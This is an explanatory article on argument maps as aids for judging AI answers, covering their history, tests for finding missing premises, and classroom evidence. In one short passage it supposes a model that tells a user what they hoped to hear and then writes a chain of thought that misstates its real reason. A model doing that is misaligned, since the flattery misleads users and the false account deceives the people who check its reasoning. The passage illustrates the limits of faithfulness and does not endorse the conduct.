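# AI-Generated Argument Maps as Aids for Evaluating Machine Reasoning

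## What an argument map shows and why AI prose might need one

An argument map is a diagram of a piece of reasoning. Each claim sits in its own box, and lines between the boxes show which claims support or oppose others. The earliest known example is in an 1826 logic textbook. Lawyers, philosophers and teachers of critical thinking have drawn many since, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now draw maps of their own answers.

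Interest in machine-drawn maps comes from a problem with machine-written prose, which can read smoothly from one sentence to the next while missing a step of the argument. Before judging whether the reasoning holds, a reader must work out what the passage claims and which claims rest on which. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a chat system that puts a map beside each answer, argues that a map does this work for the reader. The complaint about prose predates chatbots. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, a guide for teachers, hold that dense writing can give "an impressionistic sense of rigor", while the faults of a badly built map are easy to see. All three advocate the method (van Gelder developed two mapping programs), and whether ordinary readers do see the faults is an empirical question.

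### A three-sentence argument and its map

The following paragraph is short enough to map in full:

> An AI model's memory is wiped after each conversation. A being with no lasting memory has no future to lose. So ending such a model harms no one.

Its map has the conclusion at the top, and here also carries one objection that the paragraph does not mention:

```
C   Ending such a model harms no one.
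    |
    |  because (1 and 2 together)
    |
    +-- 1   An AI model's memory is wiped after each conversation.
    |
    +-- 2   A being with no lasting memory has no future to lose.
            |
            |  but
            |
            +-- 3   People with severe amnesia still have a future.
```

Claims 1 and 2 are premises, meaning claims offered in support of another claim. They are co-premises because they support C only in combination. Wiping a memory is relevant to harm only because claim 2 ties memory to having a future, and claim 2 is relevant to AI models only because claim 1 brings them under it. A claim such as "The company can restart the model at any time" would lend C some support without either of the others, so it would get its own line. Reed, Walton and Macagno, in *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, a history of the technique, call premises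 that need each other "linked" and reasons that stand alone "convergent". If a reader rejects one of two linked premises, the other no longer supports the conclusion either, whereas rejecting one convergent reason leaves the support from the others intact.

An inference is the step from premises to the claim they are meant to support. On the map it is a line, with no box and no words of its own, and in this argument the line is where the trouble lies. Claims 1 and 2 establish, at most, that the model has no future to lose. The conclusion is about harm to anyone at all. To get from one to the other, the argument needs something like "Ending a thing harms someone only if that thing has a future to lose", and the paragraph never states it. (Teachers of mapping have tests for digging out hidden premises of this kind.)

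Claim 3 is an objection, a claim that counts against another. If people who cannot form lasting memories still have a future, then claim 2 is false, and claim 1 cannot support the conclusion, C, by itself. C might still be true, but this argument would no longer support it.

An inference objection disputes the step from the premises to the conclusion, not the premises themselves. "Losing the model could harm the people who rely on it" is an inference objection because a critic can raise it while accepting claims 1 and 2. Reasoning Lab's *Tutorial 5*, part of an online course in argument mapping, gives an example from Moon-landing conspiracy theories. The theorists argue that the flag moves in the astronauts' footage and the Moon has no air, so someone shot the film on Earth. The reply that vibrations in the pole moved the flag disputes their conclusion without disputing either fact. According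 to the tutorial, inference objections are more common than objections to premises.

A rebuttal is an objection to an objection. A defender of the memory argument could answer claim 3 by pointing out that severe amnesia often spares memories from before the illness. The defender would then be accepting that people with amnesia have a future, but denying that they fit claim 2's description of beings with "no lasting memory".

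Mapmakers disagree about where an inference objection belongs. Reasoning Lab holds that such an objection means the map is incomplete, because once the mapmaker writes in every co-premise, the objection turns out to target one of them. On this view, the objection about people who rely on the model would attach to the unstated premise linking harm to a lost future. Other theorists think an objection can target the inference itself. The philosopher John Pollock, whose work Reed and colleagues summarise, gave the example of an object that looks red under a red lamp. The lamp removes the reason for thinking the object is red without providing evidence that it is some other colour.

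The choice matters to someone checking an argument because, if a map has boxes only for claims, a missing premise appears only after somebody has noticed it and added it. Until then, the line from 1 and 2 to C looks as strong as any other.

### Two centuries of diagrams

Richard Whately, an English logician and Archbishop of Dublin, told readers of his *Elements of Logic* to find the conclusion of an argument, trace it back to its grounds, and then look for the grounds of those. He suggested that students might like to draw the result as a tree, and printed one with "Ultimate Conclusion" at the root and pairs of premises branching from it. Van Gelder (2009), in *earliest argument map*, notes that the drawing is a template, not a map of an actual argument. He also finds it implausible that nobody had done this before, though he had watched for earlier cases for years and found none.

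Whately had little immediate following. In 1913, the American law professor John Henry Wigmore proposed a much more elaborate scheme for sorting the evidence in a trial. Squares stood for testimony, circles for most other facts, and triangles for considerations that explain a fact away or answer such an explanation (Goodwin, 2000, *Wigmore's Chart Method*). One of his charts concerns a man named Umilian, accused of murdering a man named Jedrusik. The chart gives Umilian a motive: Jedrusik had tried to stop his wedding by writing to a priest, falsely, that Umilian already had a family in the old country. It also includes the objection that the wedding went ahead, so the anger should have faded, and the reply that daily contact between the two men would have kept it alive. Wigmore thought a chart could lay out how a person reasons from the evidence, but could not tell them what they ought to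 believe.

The numbered circles and arrows in modern logic textbooks come from Monroe Beardsley's *Practical Logic* (1950). They are good at exposing circular arguments, but Reed and colleagues observe that neither Beardsley's diagrams nor Wigmore's charts include a way to support or question an arrow.

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin filled it in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on his model, present its parts as answers to a persistent challenger. Someone makes a claim. Asked "What have you got to go on?", they produce grounds (Toulmin's own word was "data"). Asked "How do you get there?", they state a warrant, a general licence to draw conclusions of this kind from grounds of this kind. Asked why anyone should accept the warrant, they give its backing. In Toulmin's example the claim is that a man is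 presumably British, the ground is his birth in Bermuda, and a law warrants the step. "Presumably" is a qualifier, which marks how strongly the grounds bear on the claim. Applied to the memory argument, the scheme gives this:

| Part | In the memory argument |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ending such a model harms no one. |
| Grounds | The model's memory is wiped after each conversation. |
| Warrant | If a being has no lasting memory, one may conclude that ending it harms no one. |
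| Backing | A being with no lasting memory has no future to lose. |
| Qualifier | None; the paragraph states its conclusion flatly. |
| Rebuttal | Unless other people depend on the being. |

The second sentence of the paragraph now supports the warrant instead of serving as a premise alongside the first. The paragraph left this warrant unstated, and it looks rather bold when written out. Toulmin thought of such unstated links as licences to infer and resisted treating them as hidden premises, contrary to the Reasoning Lab convention. He also used "rebuttal" to mean the exceptional conditions under which the warrant fails, whereas most mapmakers use it, as defined above, to mean an objection to an objection.

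Robert Horn applied the method on a far larger scale in a set of wall-sized maps of the debate on whether computers can think, which Alan Turing had started in 1950. Yoshimi (2004), a member of the team, counts 801 arguments from more than 380 authors in *Mapping the Structure of Debate*, grouped into 77 regions such as "Can Computers be Creative?". Each box summarizes a whole argument, so in principle each could be expanded into its own argument map. Horn (1998), in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*, concedes that the team sometimes put grounds, warrant and backing into a single box to avoid a worse tangle of arrows. A debate map like this shows who answered whom, but a gap inside any one argument can stay as hidden as it was in the original article. It also doesn't show which side is right, and Horn reports that many scholars who saw the maps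 asked what the answer was.

Software made argument mapping a classroom routine. From the late 1990s, van Gelder's group at the University of Melbourne developed *Reason!Able* and its successor, *Rationale*, which let students type claims into boxes and rearrange them. Van Gelder (2015) reports in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* that students on courses built around this practice improved on tests of critical thinking. The programs could not read a text, and they accepted whatever a student typed, including two claims in one box or half a sentence.

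A language model can convert finished text into a map or write a map as part of its answer. For the first approach, the prompt printed in *Graphionale* (2026) instructs a model to pick out the claims, shorten them, sort them into premises, sub-conclusions and a main conclusion, and connect them with arrows. The arrows may show only support, "never opposition", so a map of the memory argument could not show claim 3 as an objection. Adding implied premises is optional, so the map might also omit the unstated link between a lost future and harm. The chat system of Nowak and colleagues takes the second approach and can write its maps in any of four formats, one of them Toulmin's.

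### Mind maps, flow charts and chains of thought

Davies and colleagues distinguish argument maps, which show inferential relations between claims, from mind maps, which can look similar but show associations. Each claim in an argument map is a full sentence that a person can accept or reject. A mind map of "AI memory" might have branches labelled "privacy", "amnesia" and "deletion", and a reader could not disagree with any of them because none is a claim. Van Gelder excludes Venn diagrams on similar grounds, since their circles do not stand for whole propositions.

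A flow chart is easy to confuse with an argument map because both have boxes and arrows. An arrow in a flow chart means "and then", while an arrow in an argument map means "which is a reason to believe". A flow chart of the memory argument might run from "consider the model's memory" to "consider what a future requires" to "conclude". It would show the order of the steps accurately, but not whether any step follows logically from another.

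AI systems create a risk of confusing flow charts with argument maps because of how they display their reasoning. A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out as text, usually before its answer. It is one form of rationale, the general term for any reasoning an AI system displays with an answer, in prose or in a diagram. The steps in a chain of thought appear in sequence and can include false starts, repetitions and checks that lead nowhere. Putting these steps in boxes in the same order produces a flow chart. To make an argument map, someone or something has to decide which steps the conclusion depends on.

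Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their maps show a model's stated reasoning and not its internal computation, and that a chain of thought can misrepresent the real reason for an answer. Suppose a model concludes that deletion harms no one because the user plainly hoped to hear it, then adds sentences about memory that played no part in reaching that conclusion. A map could match those sentences word for word and so have high text fidelity, which is accuracy about the argument in the text. The rationale would still lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which displayed reasoning reflects what led the model to its answer, and drawing the map more carefully would not fix this.

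### Building, reading and checking

People use argument maps for three purposes, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

Students build argument maps to learn. According to van Gelder, the most common exercise is to map the argument in a short text, which even philosophers can find surprisingly hard. The map is disposable because the teacher wants students to reason better later without one.

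Reading a map that somebody else has made skips that work. A reader of the memory map doesn't have to work out that claims 1 and 2 depend on each other, because the bracket already joins them. That might let the reader concentrate on judging the argument, or it might remove the effort that made the exercise worthwhile.

Checking a model's answer against a map that the same model drew adds a further difficulty, because the model may leave the same premise out of both its prose and the map, or add a premise to the map that the prose never relied on. Readers may also accept a wrong answer (over-trust) or reject a right one (under-trust), and a tidy diagram could plausibly push them either way. Someone looking for mistakes may raise a false alarm over sound reasoning, or correctly sense that something is wrong but not manage error localisation, which means identifying the step that fails, such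 as the line below C in the memory argument. Nowak and colleagues have built a system for this third use, and their next steps include a study of whether its maps help people detect errors that researchers have planted.

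## Reasons to expect a diagram to help or mislead

Most of the theory behind argument maps comes from research on other kinds of pictures. Van Gelder's case for the maps is that reasoning is complex and visualization helps people cope with complexity, so drawing the reasoning should help. He treats this as a plausible guess that needs evidence, and in 2015 he noted that little research had examined why mapping might work. But different visualizations, such as an underground railway map and a chest X-ray, help in quite different ways. Predicting how an argument map will affect someone reading an AI answer therefore requires knowing which mental work it saves them.

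### Less searching

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, observe that a diagram and a text can hold the same information but differ in how easy they are to use. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other.

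Their first example is a physics problem in which two weights hang from an arrangement of three pulleys and several ropes, and the task is to find the ratio between the weights. Larkin and Simon wrote the problem out as a list of statements and worked through how a simple program would solve it by searching down the list. Then they gave the same statements locations, as if on a drawing. Both versions take the same seven inferences to reach the answer, which is that the second weight is five times the first. The list version has to examine 138 items along the way, while the version with locations never has more than two neighbouring spots to try next. So the saving is in finding the relevant facts. Larkin and Simon consider inference itself "largely independent of representation". (All of this is a model of problem solving. They did not time people doing it.)

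This part of the theory applies fairly well to argument maps. A map places the premises directly below the claim they support, whereas in prose they may be several paragraphs apart, and the claim may come before, between or after them. The memory-wipe argument is only three sentences long, so mapping it saves hardly any searching, but a map of a ten-page answer could save much more.

Larkin and Simon think diagrams save at least as much effort in a second way, by making things easier to recognize. A drawing of two parallel lines and a third line crossing both shows eight angles that aren't mentioned in the wording of the problem, and a reader can pick out the matching pairs with almost no effort. An argument map can't help in the same way, because only the mapmaker's judgement determines which boxes a line joins, whereas the positions of the angles follow from geometry.

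A map of a real text also seldom contains exactly the same information as the text. The bracket on the memory-wipe map, for instance, adds the mapmaker's interpretation of the paragraph. This is useful if the interpretation is correct, but if it is wrong, the reader quickly picks up the wrong structure.

Larkin and Simon add that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it. Physics professors complain that their students "refuse to draw diagrams", and Larkin and Simon's explanation is that students who lack rules for drawing conclusions from a diagram will find it largely useless. Someone who has never learned what co-premises are could think the bracket is there only to tidy the page.

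### When checking costs less than trusting

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against the ease of accepting it. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations do not reduce overreliance. On this account, people had little incentive to read the explanations because doing so took about as much effort as doing the task unaided.

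They tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference to over-trust on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. In another study, participants who got the route as written directions beside the maze ("left, left, up, right, down...") accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as those who got no explanation. Paying a bonus for correct answers also reduced over-trust, as one would expect if people weigh effort against benefit.

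*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A route through a maze is slow to find but quick to check, so showing the route helps. Highlighting the words that led an AI to classify a film review as positive doesn't help much, because those words may be positive even when the review as a whole is negative.

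Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the person and the AI also did better together when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. One of the three involved logical-reasoning questions with written rationales, which are close to what an argument map would display. Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were published, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

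They argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. If that is right, a map could be worth reading even if its reasons played no part in producing the model's answer, as long as the reader can check whether they support the conclusion. Such a map would be enough for a reader who wants to know whether deleting a model harms anyone, but not for one who wants to know why the model said that it doesn't.

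How much of this applies to arguments depends on what the reader is checking. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from psychology between "intellective" tasks, which have an answer that one person can demonstrate to another, and "judgmental" tasks, which do not. The memory-wipe argument involves both. A map should make it easier to check whether the conclusion follows from claims 1 and 2, which is close to a logic puzzle. It doesn't make it easier to judge whether a being without lasting memory has a future.

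Finding a flaw in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. If the highlighted route crosses a wall, the maze may still have a way out. Similarly, a reader who finds the flaw in the memory-wipe argument hasn't learned that deletion harms someone. Fok and Weld warn that people may under-trust a right answer, rejecting it because the reason given for it is wrong.

An AI-drawn map also adds work that the highlighted route did not. The map may misrepresent the prose beside it, so a careful reader has to compare the two before starting on the reasoning. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their participants explanations of perfect quality, and anyone could see whether a line went through a wall. They also caution that their results may not extend to questions without a correct answer, which would include a good deal of philosophy.

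### The rabbit rule and the holding hands rule

Missing premises don't appear on a map by themselves, so teachers of mapping have devised tests for finding them. The first is the rabbit rule, named for the idea that a rabbit can come out of a hat only if somebody put it in. Austhink's *The Rabbit Rule* (2006), part of an online tutorial from a developer of mapping software, states that every significant term in the conclusion must appear in at least one premise. The University of Melbourne's *Workshop 2 Slides* (2023) apply this rule to the argument that schools should ban uniforms because uniforms are expensive. The conclusion mentions banning but the premise doesn't, so the argument needs another premise such as "we should ban expensive things", which few people would accept once they saw it written down.

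The second test applies to the premises. Austhink's *Holding Hands* (2006) requires any significant term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion to appear in another premise of the same reason. A match elsewhere on the map doesn't count.

Applied to the memory-wipe map, the tests give these results:

| Term | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Conclusion and claim 1 | Passes |
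| Memory | Claims 1 and 2 | Passes |
| Ending | Conclusion only | Fails the rabbit rule |
| Harms no one | Conclusion only | Fails the rabbit rule |
| Future to lose | Claim 2 only | Fails the holding hands rule |
| Being | Claim 2 only | Fails the holding hands rule |

"Harms" appears in the conclusion and in no premise, while "future to lose" appears in a premise and leads nowhere. A single extra co-premise can connect them, along with "ending":

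```
C   Ending such a model harms no one.
    |
    |  because (1, 2 and 4 together)
    |
    +-- 1   An AI model's memory is wiped after each conversation.
    |
    +-- 2   A being with no lasting memory has no future to lose.
    |
    +-- 4   Ending a thing harms someone only if that thing
            has a future to lose.
```

The remaining term, "being", may mean no more than "thing", in which case a change of wording fixes the problem. If it means something more, such as a creature with a point of view, the argument also needs the premise that an AI model is a being in that sense, which many people would dispute.

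Austhink's *Using the Rabbit Rule* (2006) describes the tests as giving "strong clues" about what the new premise should be, but leaves the rest to thought. Claim 4, for example, could instead be "Ending a thing harms that thing only if it has a future to lose." This version is easier to believe because it allows that deleting the model might harm the people who relied on it, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that ending the model does not harm the model itself. A language model filling the gap could write either version, and a reader who skimmed the map might not notice which one it had used.

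Any argument can also be made to pass by adding a premise of the form "if all that is true, then so is the conclusion". For this reason, Austhink's *No Danglers* (2006), which combines the two rules, warns that good structure does not make a good argument. The tests are still worth running because they turn a vague unease about a line into a sentence that somebody can deny.

### Flaws that a map can and cannot expose

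A reader who knows the conventions should be able to spot some flaws from the layout alone. Others leave no trace on it:

| Flaw | How it looks on the map |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | A box with nothing beneath it |
| Missing premise | A term that occurs in only one box, for a reader who applies the tests |
| Circular argument | The conclusion turns up again among its own premises |
| Unanswered objection | An objection with no rebuttal attached |
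| False premise | The same as a true one |
| Word used in two senses | A sound connection between two boxes |
| Objection nobody drew | Blank space |
| Weak reason | The same as a strong one |

Claims 1 and 2 illustrate the problem with truth. Claim 1 describes how a product works, and anyone with access to the documentation could settle it. Claim 2 is a contestable thesis about what gives a being a future. Both appear on the map as identical boxes on identical lines, and without the amnesia objection a reader would see no reason there to spend longer on claim 2.

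Ambiguity is worse, because the two tests count a repeated word as a match even when its meaning changes. "Memory" passed because it occurs in both premises. In claim 1 it means a record of past conversations, but claim 2 is plausible only if "no lasting memory" means that nothing the being has learned stays with it. A model that keeps no record of its conversations still retains what it learned in training. Claim 1 therefore doesn't bring AI models under claim 2, even though the words match.

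A map also leaves out objections that its maker never thought of. For example, a model deleted halfway through a conversation would otherwise have had the rest of that conversation ahead of it, so perhaps it did have a future to lose, if a short one. The map has no box for this objection, and a reader can't tell whether the space is empty because nobody has an objection or because nobody has looked for one.

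The map also doesn't show how much weight each reason carries. If it added the separate reason that the company can restart the model, a reader would see two lines of support but not how much the second adds. Some systems address this by attaching computed strengths to the boxes.

### Split attention and false confidence

Split attention is the extra effort of combining two separate sources, which requires keeping part of one in mind while looking at the other. The chat system of Nowak and colleagues puts its map beside the prose answer, so anyone who wants to compare them has to go back and forth. The maze studies hint that this placement could be a problem. The highlighted route, which worked, was on the maze itself, while the written route, which didn't, was off to one side. An argument map is a drawing, like the highlighted route, but this one is off to the side, like the written route.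 Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the format and the position at the same time, so their results can't show whether the written route failed because of its format or its position. Either way, a map adds to the reading unless it is good enough for the reader to skip the prose.

The other worry is that a map could make people feel they understand an argument when they have only seen its structure. Psychologists call a closely related effect the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises the classic finding that people think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until they are asked to explain it in detail. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, one suspected cause is that people focus on the visible parts of a device and neglect the hidden ones.

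AI explanations can produce the same illusion. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, by Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, studied it in people without technical training. According to *Irresponsible Counselors*, participants felt they understood the system after seeing its explanations, then did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Explanations are especially easy to misread when users struggle to notice what is missing, according to earlier work cited in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025). Readers of an argument map may well have this difficulty when the map leaves out an objection.

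Fisher and Keil, in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, asked people to rate how well they could justify a position they held, then to rate it again after producing the argument. People overestimated their ability, especially on issues they cared about more. Producing an argument exposes this overconfidence, but someone reading a finished map doesn't have to produce one. So building a map might lower someone's confidence while reading one leaves it unchanged.

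None of these experiments used argument maps, and the same suspicion applies to prose. Davies and colleagues think that dense writing creates a false impression of rigour, whereas the flaws in a bad map are easy to see. They could be right about a map with half-sentences in its boxes. But a fluent language model is unlikely to write half-sentences, and its maps may look tidy even when the argument is bad.

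### Can a map represent a real dispute?

In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains why he turns down every grant application that proposes to improve debate by mapping arguments. He objects that almost no real argument has the form a map requires.

Alexander's example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. People will first argue about whether it is true, and the best answer is that certain measures hurt certain indicators in certain circumstances. Even if everyone accepted the claim, it wouldn't follow that lockdowns are bad. To reach that conclusion, someone has to estimate the economic damage, add the other harms, weigh the total against the benefits of a specific proposal, and have some theory of what makes outcomes good. Even then, a critic might object that lockdowns violate civil rights regardless of the totals. Alexander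 concedes that more boxes would improve the map, but he thinks it would still mislead, because the conclusion should carry a probability and a chain of boxes encourages people to point at one link and shout "fallacy".

His second complaint is that the mistakes maps are supposed to catch rarely cause disputes. People who have to give up a false claim usually keep their position and defend it on other grounds. Alexander recalls a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest it came to an answer was that some participants put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust such arguments and think things rarely change very fast. Neither side had a fact wrong or committed a fallacy.

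*Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* is Jamie Joyce's reply on behalf of the Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public controversies. (Joyce had Claude rewrite the piece in Alexander's style.) Joyce argues that the cascade of further questions in the lockdown example is the map. Each question about magnitude, alternatives or rights becomes a nested entry with its own evidence and objections. The arrows don't have to stand for strict deduction either, and the Society Library uses more than twenty relations, including "qualifies", "presupposes" and "makes less probable".

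Joyce also thinks Alexander has the wrong users in mind. People arguing online want to win, and no map will change that. Joyce sees the map as being for people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow, much as a trial record serves the jury and the appeal court more than the lawyers. Alexander suggested that maps might suit people with poor working memory, and Joyce replies that everyone needs to write down a thousand-part argument because nobody can hold one in their head.

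The reply deals with the charges that maps are too simple and that they are made to look like syllogisms. It also deals with the shortage of users, at least for anyone reading an AI answer, since that person is an inquirer and needs no opponent. Richer maps can hold more of a dispute, but they are larger and take more work to check. Joyce's map of the debate over a Californian nuclear plant is too large to show on one screen, and the saving in effort that Larkin and Simon described depends on having related items next to each other. A reader must also learn what twenty kinds of arrow mean.

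Only the point about weighing still holds. Joyce grants that real debates usually come down to how people weigh different kinds of evidence, and suggests that users could apply probabilities or some other weighting to the map. Users could then record their weights on the map, but they would still have to work out what those weights should be.

Alexander's second complaint is only partly right about philosophical arguments. Philosophers often state their premises as generalisations, which a single counterexample can refute. The memory-wipe argument, as written, does fail because of a missing premise, and a map helps to find it. If its author then argued instead that the company can always restart the model, the map would at least record the change of grounds.

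But suppose the author sticks to claim 2 and rejects the amnesia objection, accepting the uncomfortable conclusion that people with severe amnesia have no future to lose either. The map now shows claims 2 and 3 in conflict. Some readers will trust their reaction to the amnesia case and drop the theory, while others will trust the theory and explain the reaction away. This is the same kind of disagreement as the one on Alexander's panel. A mapmaker could add a box about how far to trust intuitions about cases, but readers who disagree about amnesia will probably disagree about that box too.

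## Classroom studies in which students build maps

Teachers use argument mapping in class to help students reason better. Since the late 1990s, several have measured whether this happens, usually by giving a class one critical-thinking test at the start of a semester and another at the end. Scores go up, often by a lot. But they also go up in courses without maps, and slightly among young people who aren't at university, so the size of a gain means little without a comparison.

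Researchers express these results as effect sizes, which give the difference between two groups, or one group's gain over time, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). This lets them compare studies that used different tests. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Abrami and colleagues (2015) provide a baseline. They pooled studies of all kinds of critical-thinking teaching, with learners from elementary school to adulthood. *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*, Clearing House Unterricht's summary of their work for teachers, reports an average effect size of 0.30 across 341 effects. An effect of that size gives a student who received the teaching about a 60% chance of outscoring one who did not. Abrami and colleagues started with 867 studies and dropped the weaker ones because they had found that a study's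 design influenced its results.

Courses that combined discussion, realistic problems and mentoring did better than this average, reaching 0.57, though only 19 studies tested the combination.

### What students do in a week

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton. Fifteen students met for three hours each week. In groups of two or three, they used mapping software to work through three or four excerpts from professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". Three instructors walked around the room and helped, but they rarely explained what a reading meant because they wanted students to work that out by building the map.

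Homework took another five and a half hours on average. For the first four weeks, students filled in the blanks on maps that the instructors had partly drawn, and after that they drew their own from scratch. They could take a draft to a weekly help session and revise it before handing it in. The instructors then wrote individual comments, often with a model map attached, but gave no grades during the semester. They also adjusted the homework so that students would rate its difficulty at about four out of five.

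Many of the comments concerned the maps' structure. A common mistake was to draw co-premises as independent reasons. A student would make this mistake by giving claims 1 and 2 of the memory-wipe argument separate lines. Students also added unnecessary premises and left out assumptions that an argument required.

According to van Gelder, students in other courses map their own arguments, sometimes to prepare for an essay, or turn a map into prose. He considers good feedback essential and says a key obstacle to wider use is that too few people have the skill to give it.

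### The Melbourne courses

Van Gelder's group at the University of Melbourne gave students the multiple-choice California Critical Thinking Skills Test before and after a semester of argument mapping. The group counted the better of each student's two scores for 5% of the course mark to make sure students tried. Scores rose by about 20%, which van Gelder converts to an effect size of 0.87. In a 2006 blog post, he puts the usual gain at about 0.8 standard deviations, "semester after semester".

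These courses had no comparison group, so the figure includes whatever the students would have gained anyway. To estimate that gain, Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, collected 119 results from 52 studies of undergraduates. Each result was a gain between two tests, which she converted to a gain per semester. The last column below gives the range that probably contains the true average.

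| Type of course | Results | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, with no critical-thinking teaching | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Philosophy, with no critical-thinking teaching | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Other subjects, with some critical thinking added | 27 | 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.43 |
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, without maps | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
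| Critical thinking in another department | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, with maps | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| The same, with lots of mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The table gives a fairer comparison than setting Melbourne's 0.8 against the 0.30 of Abrami and colleagues. The 0.30 comes from studies that compared groups, so it leaves out what students gain by getting older or retaking a test, while Melbourne's figure includes those gains. Every number in the table is a gain over time, and students in the courses with maps still gained twice as much as those in the other critical-thinking courses in philosophy departments.

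The seven practice-heavy results in the bottom row are apparently also counted among the ten in the row above, because the categories add up to 126 results, seven more than the total. If so, the two rows differ by only three results. Álvarez Ortiz warns that their intervals overlap too much to show that extra practice helps.

The comparison is also not fully independent of the Melbourne group. Van Gelder conceived the project and supervised it as a master's thesis, and his team had already gathered much of the data. The thesis does include unpublished studies, which helps guard against publication bias, and it uses only results from objective multiple-choice tests.

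By 2015, van Gelder had pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester mapping courses in Australia, Europe and the United States. The average gain was about 0.7, and it was 0.85 in the 15 courses where mapping was the main activity, with plenty of homework and skilled instructors. The pool draws on published work by Twardy (2004), by Harrell, who teaches philosophy with argument diagrams, and by Butchart and colleagues (2009), whose software gives students automatic feedback on their maps. Van Gelder doesn't report a figure for each course, so readers can't tell from his results whether Butchart's software did as well as a human instructor.

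### The Princeton seminar

The Princeton study is stronger because it had a comparison group. Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen and colleagues tested 105 seminar students and 56 other first-year students. They could not assign students at random, so for the comparison group they concentrated on recruiting students who had wanted to take the seminar but hadn't got a place. Both groups answered logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, at the start of the semester and again 85 days later. These questions involve a good deal of argument analysis but look very different from the seminar's exercises.

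Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly on the second test than on the first, while the other students improved by about half a question. Cullen and colleagues report the difference as an effect size of 0.71, which is hard to compare with the effect sizes above. They divide the seminar's lead of 2.1 questions by the spread of the students' gains, about 3 questions, while Álvarez Ortiz divides by the spread of students' scores. Scores on the first test at Princeton had a spread of 4.1 questions, and dividing by that gives an effect size of about 0.5.

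The comparison students had also started 1.5 questions ahead, and students with low first scores tended to improve more. Once Cullen and colleagues adjusted for this, the seminar's advantage shrank to 1.5 questions, or a little under 0.4 on the same scale. This is still a clear improvement, close to what Abrami and colleagues found for critical-thinking teaching in general.

Testing the seminar's students on LSAT questions may have made their gains look smaller beside Melbourne's, though. In earlier research led by Neil Thomason, students took both the LSAT questions and the California test used at Melbourne. Their gains on the California test matched those in previous studies, but their gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. Nobody knows exactly why. Cullen and colleagues point out that the two versions of the California test share some identical or nearly identical questions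 and are not statistically equivalent. If this inflates gains on the California test, Melbourne's effect of 0.8 is too high, and the seminar's effect of 0.4 or 0.5 on the LSAT questions is better than it looks in comparison.

Cullen and colleagues also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 from a large introductory lecture course, on the same readings and topics. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay judged the seminar essays better structured, more accurate and better informed about the arguments. The overall difference was 0.87, but with so few essays the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48. The result is still encouraging, because writing essays is more like what the students will have to do elsewhere than answering multiple-choice questions.

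### Maps or practice?

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement came from the maps. The comparison students took Princeton's ordinary courses and had no special training in analysing arguments, whether in diagrams or in prose. The seminar students had maps, about ten hours of practice a week, constant feedback and three instructors for every fifteen people, any of which could have helped.

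In the 2006 post, van Gelder describes the Melbourne method as lots of practice with argument-mapping software, and calls practice the "first and most important" ingredient. He complains that other teachers who try to reproduce the results keep the maps but cut the practice, and so get smaller gains. This may well explain the disappointing replications, but it also suggests that maps have little effect on their own. The practice might have worked nearly as well without them.

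Van Gelder argues that an hour of mapping is better practice than an hour of lectures or discussion, so students learn more for the same effort. To test this, researchers could run two courses with the same texts, hours and feedback, with students mapping the arguments in one and analysing them in prose in the other. In 2015, van Gelder wrote that nobody had run such a trial with a large number of randomly assigned students. Universities make it difficult to set up two versions of a course, and it is hard to keep the content and the students' motivation equal.

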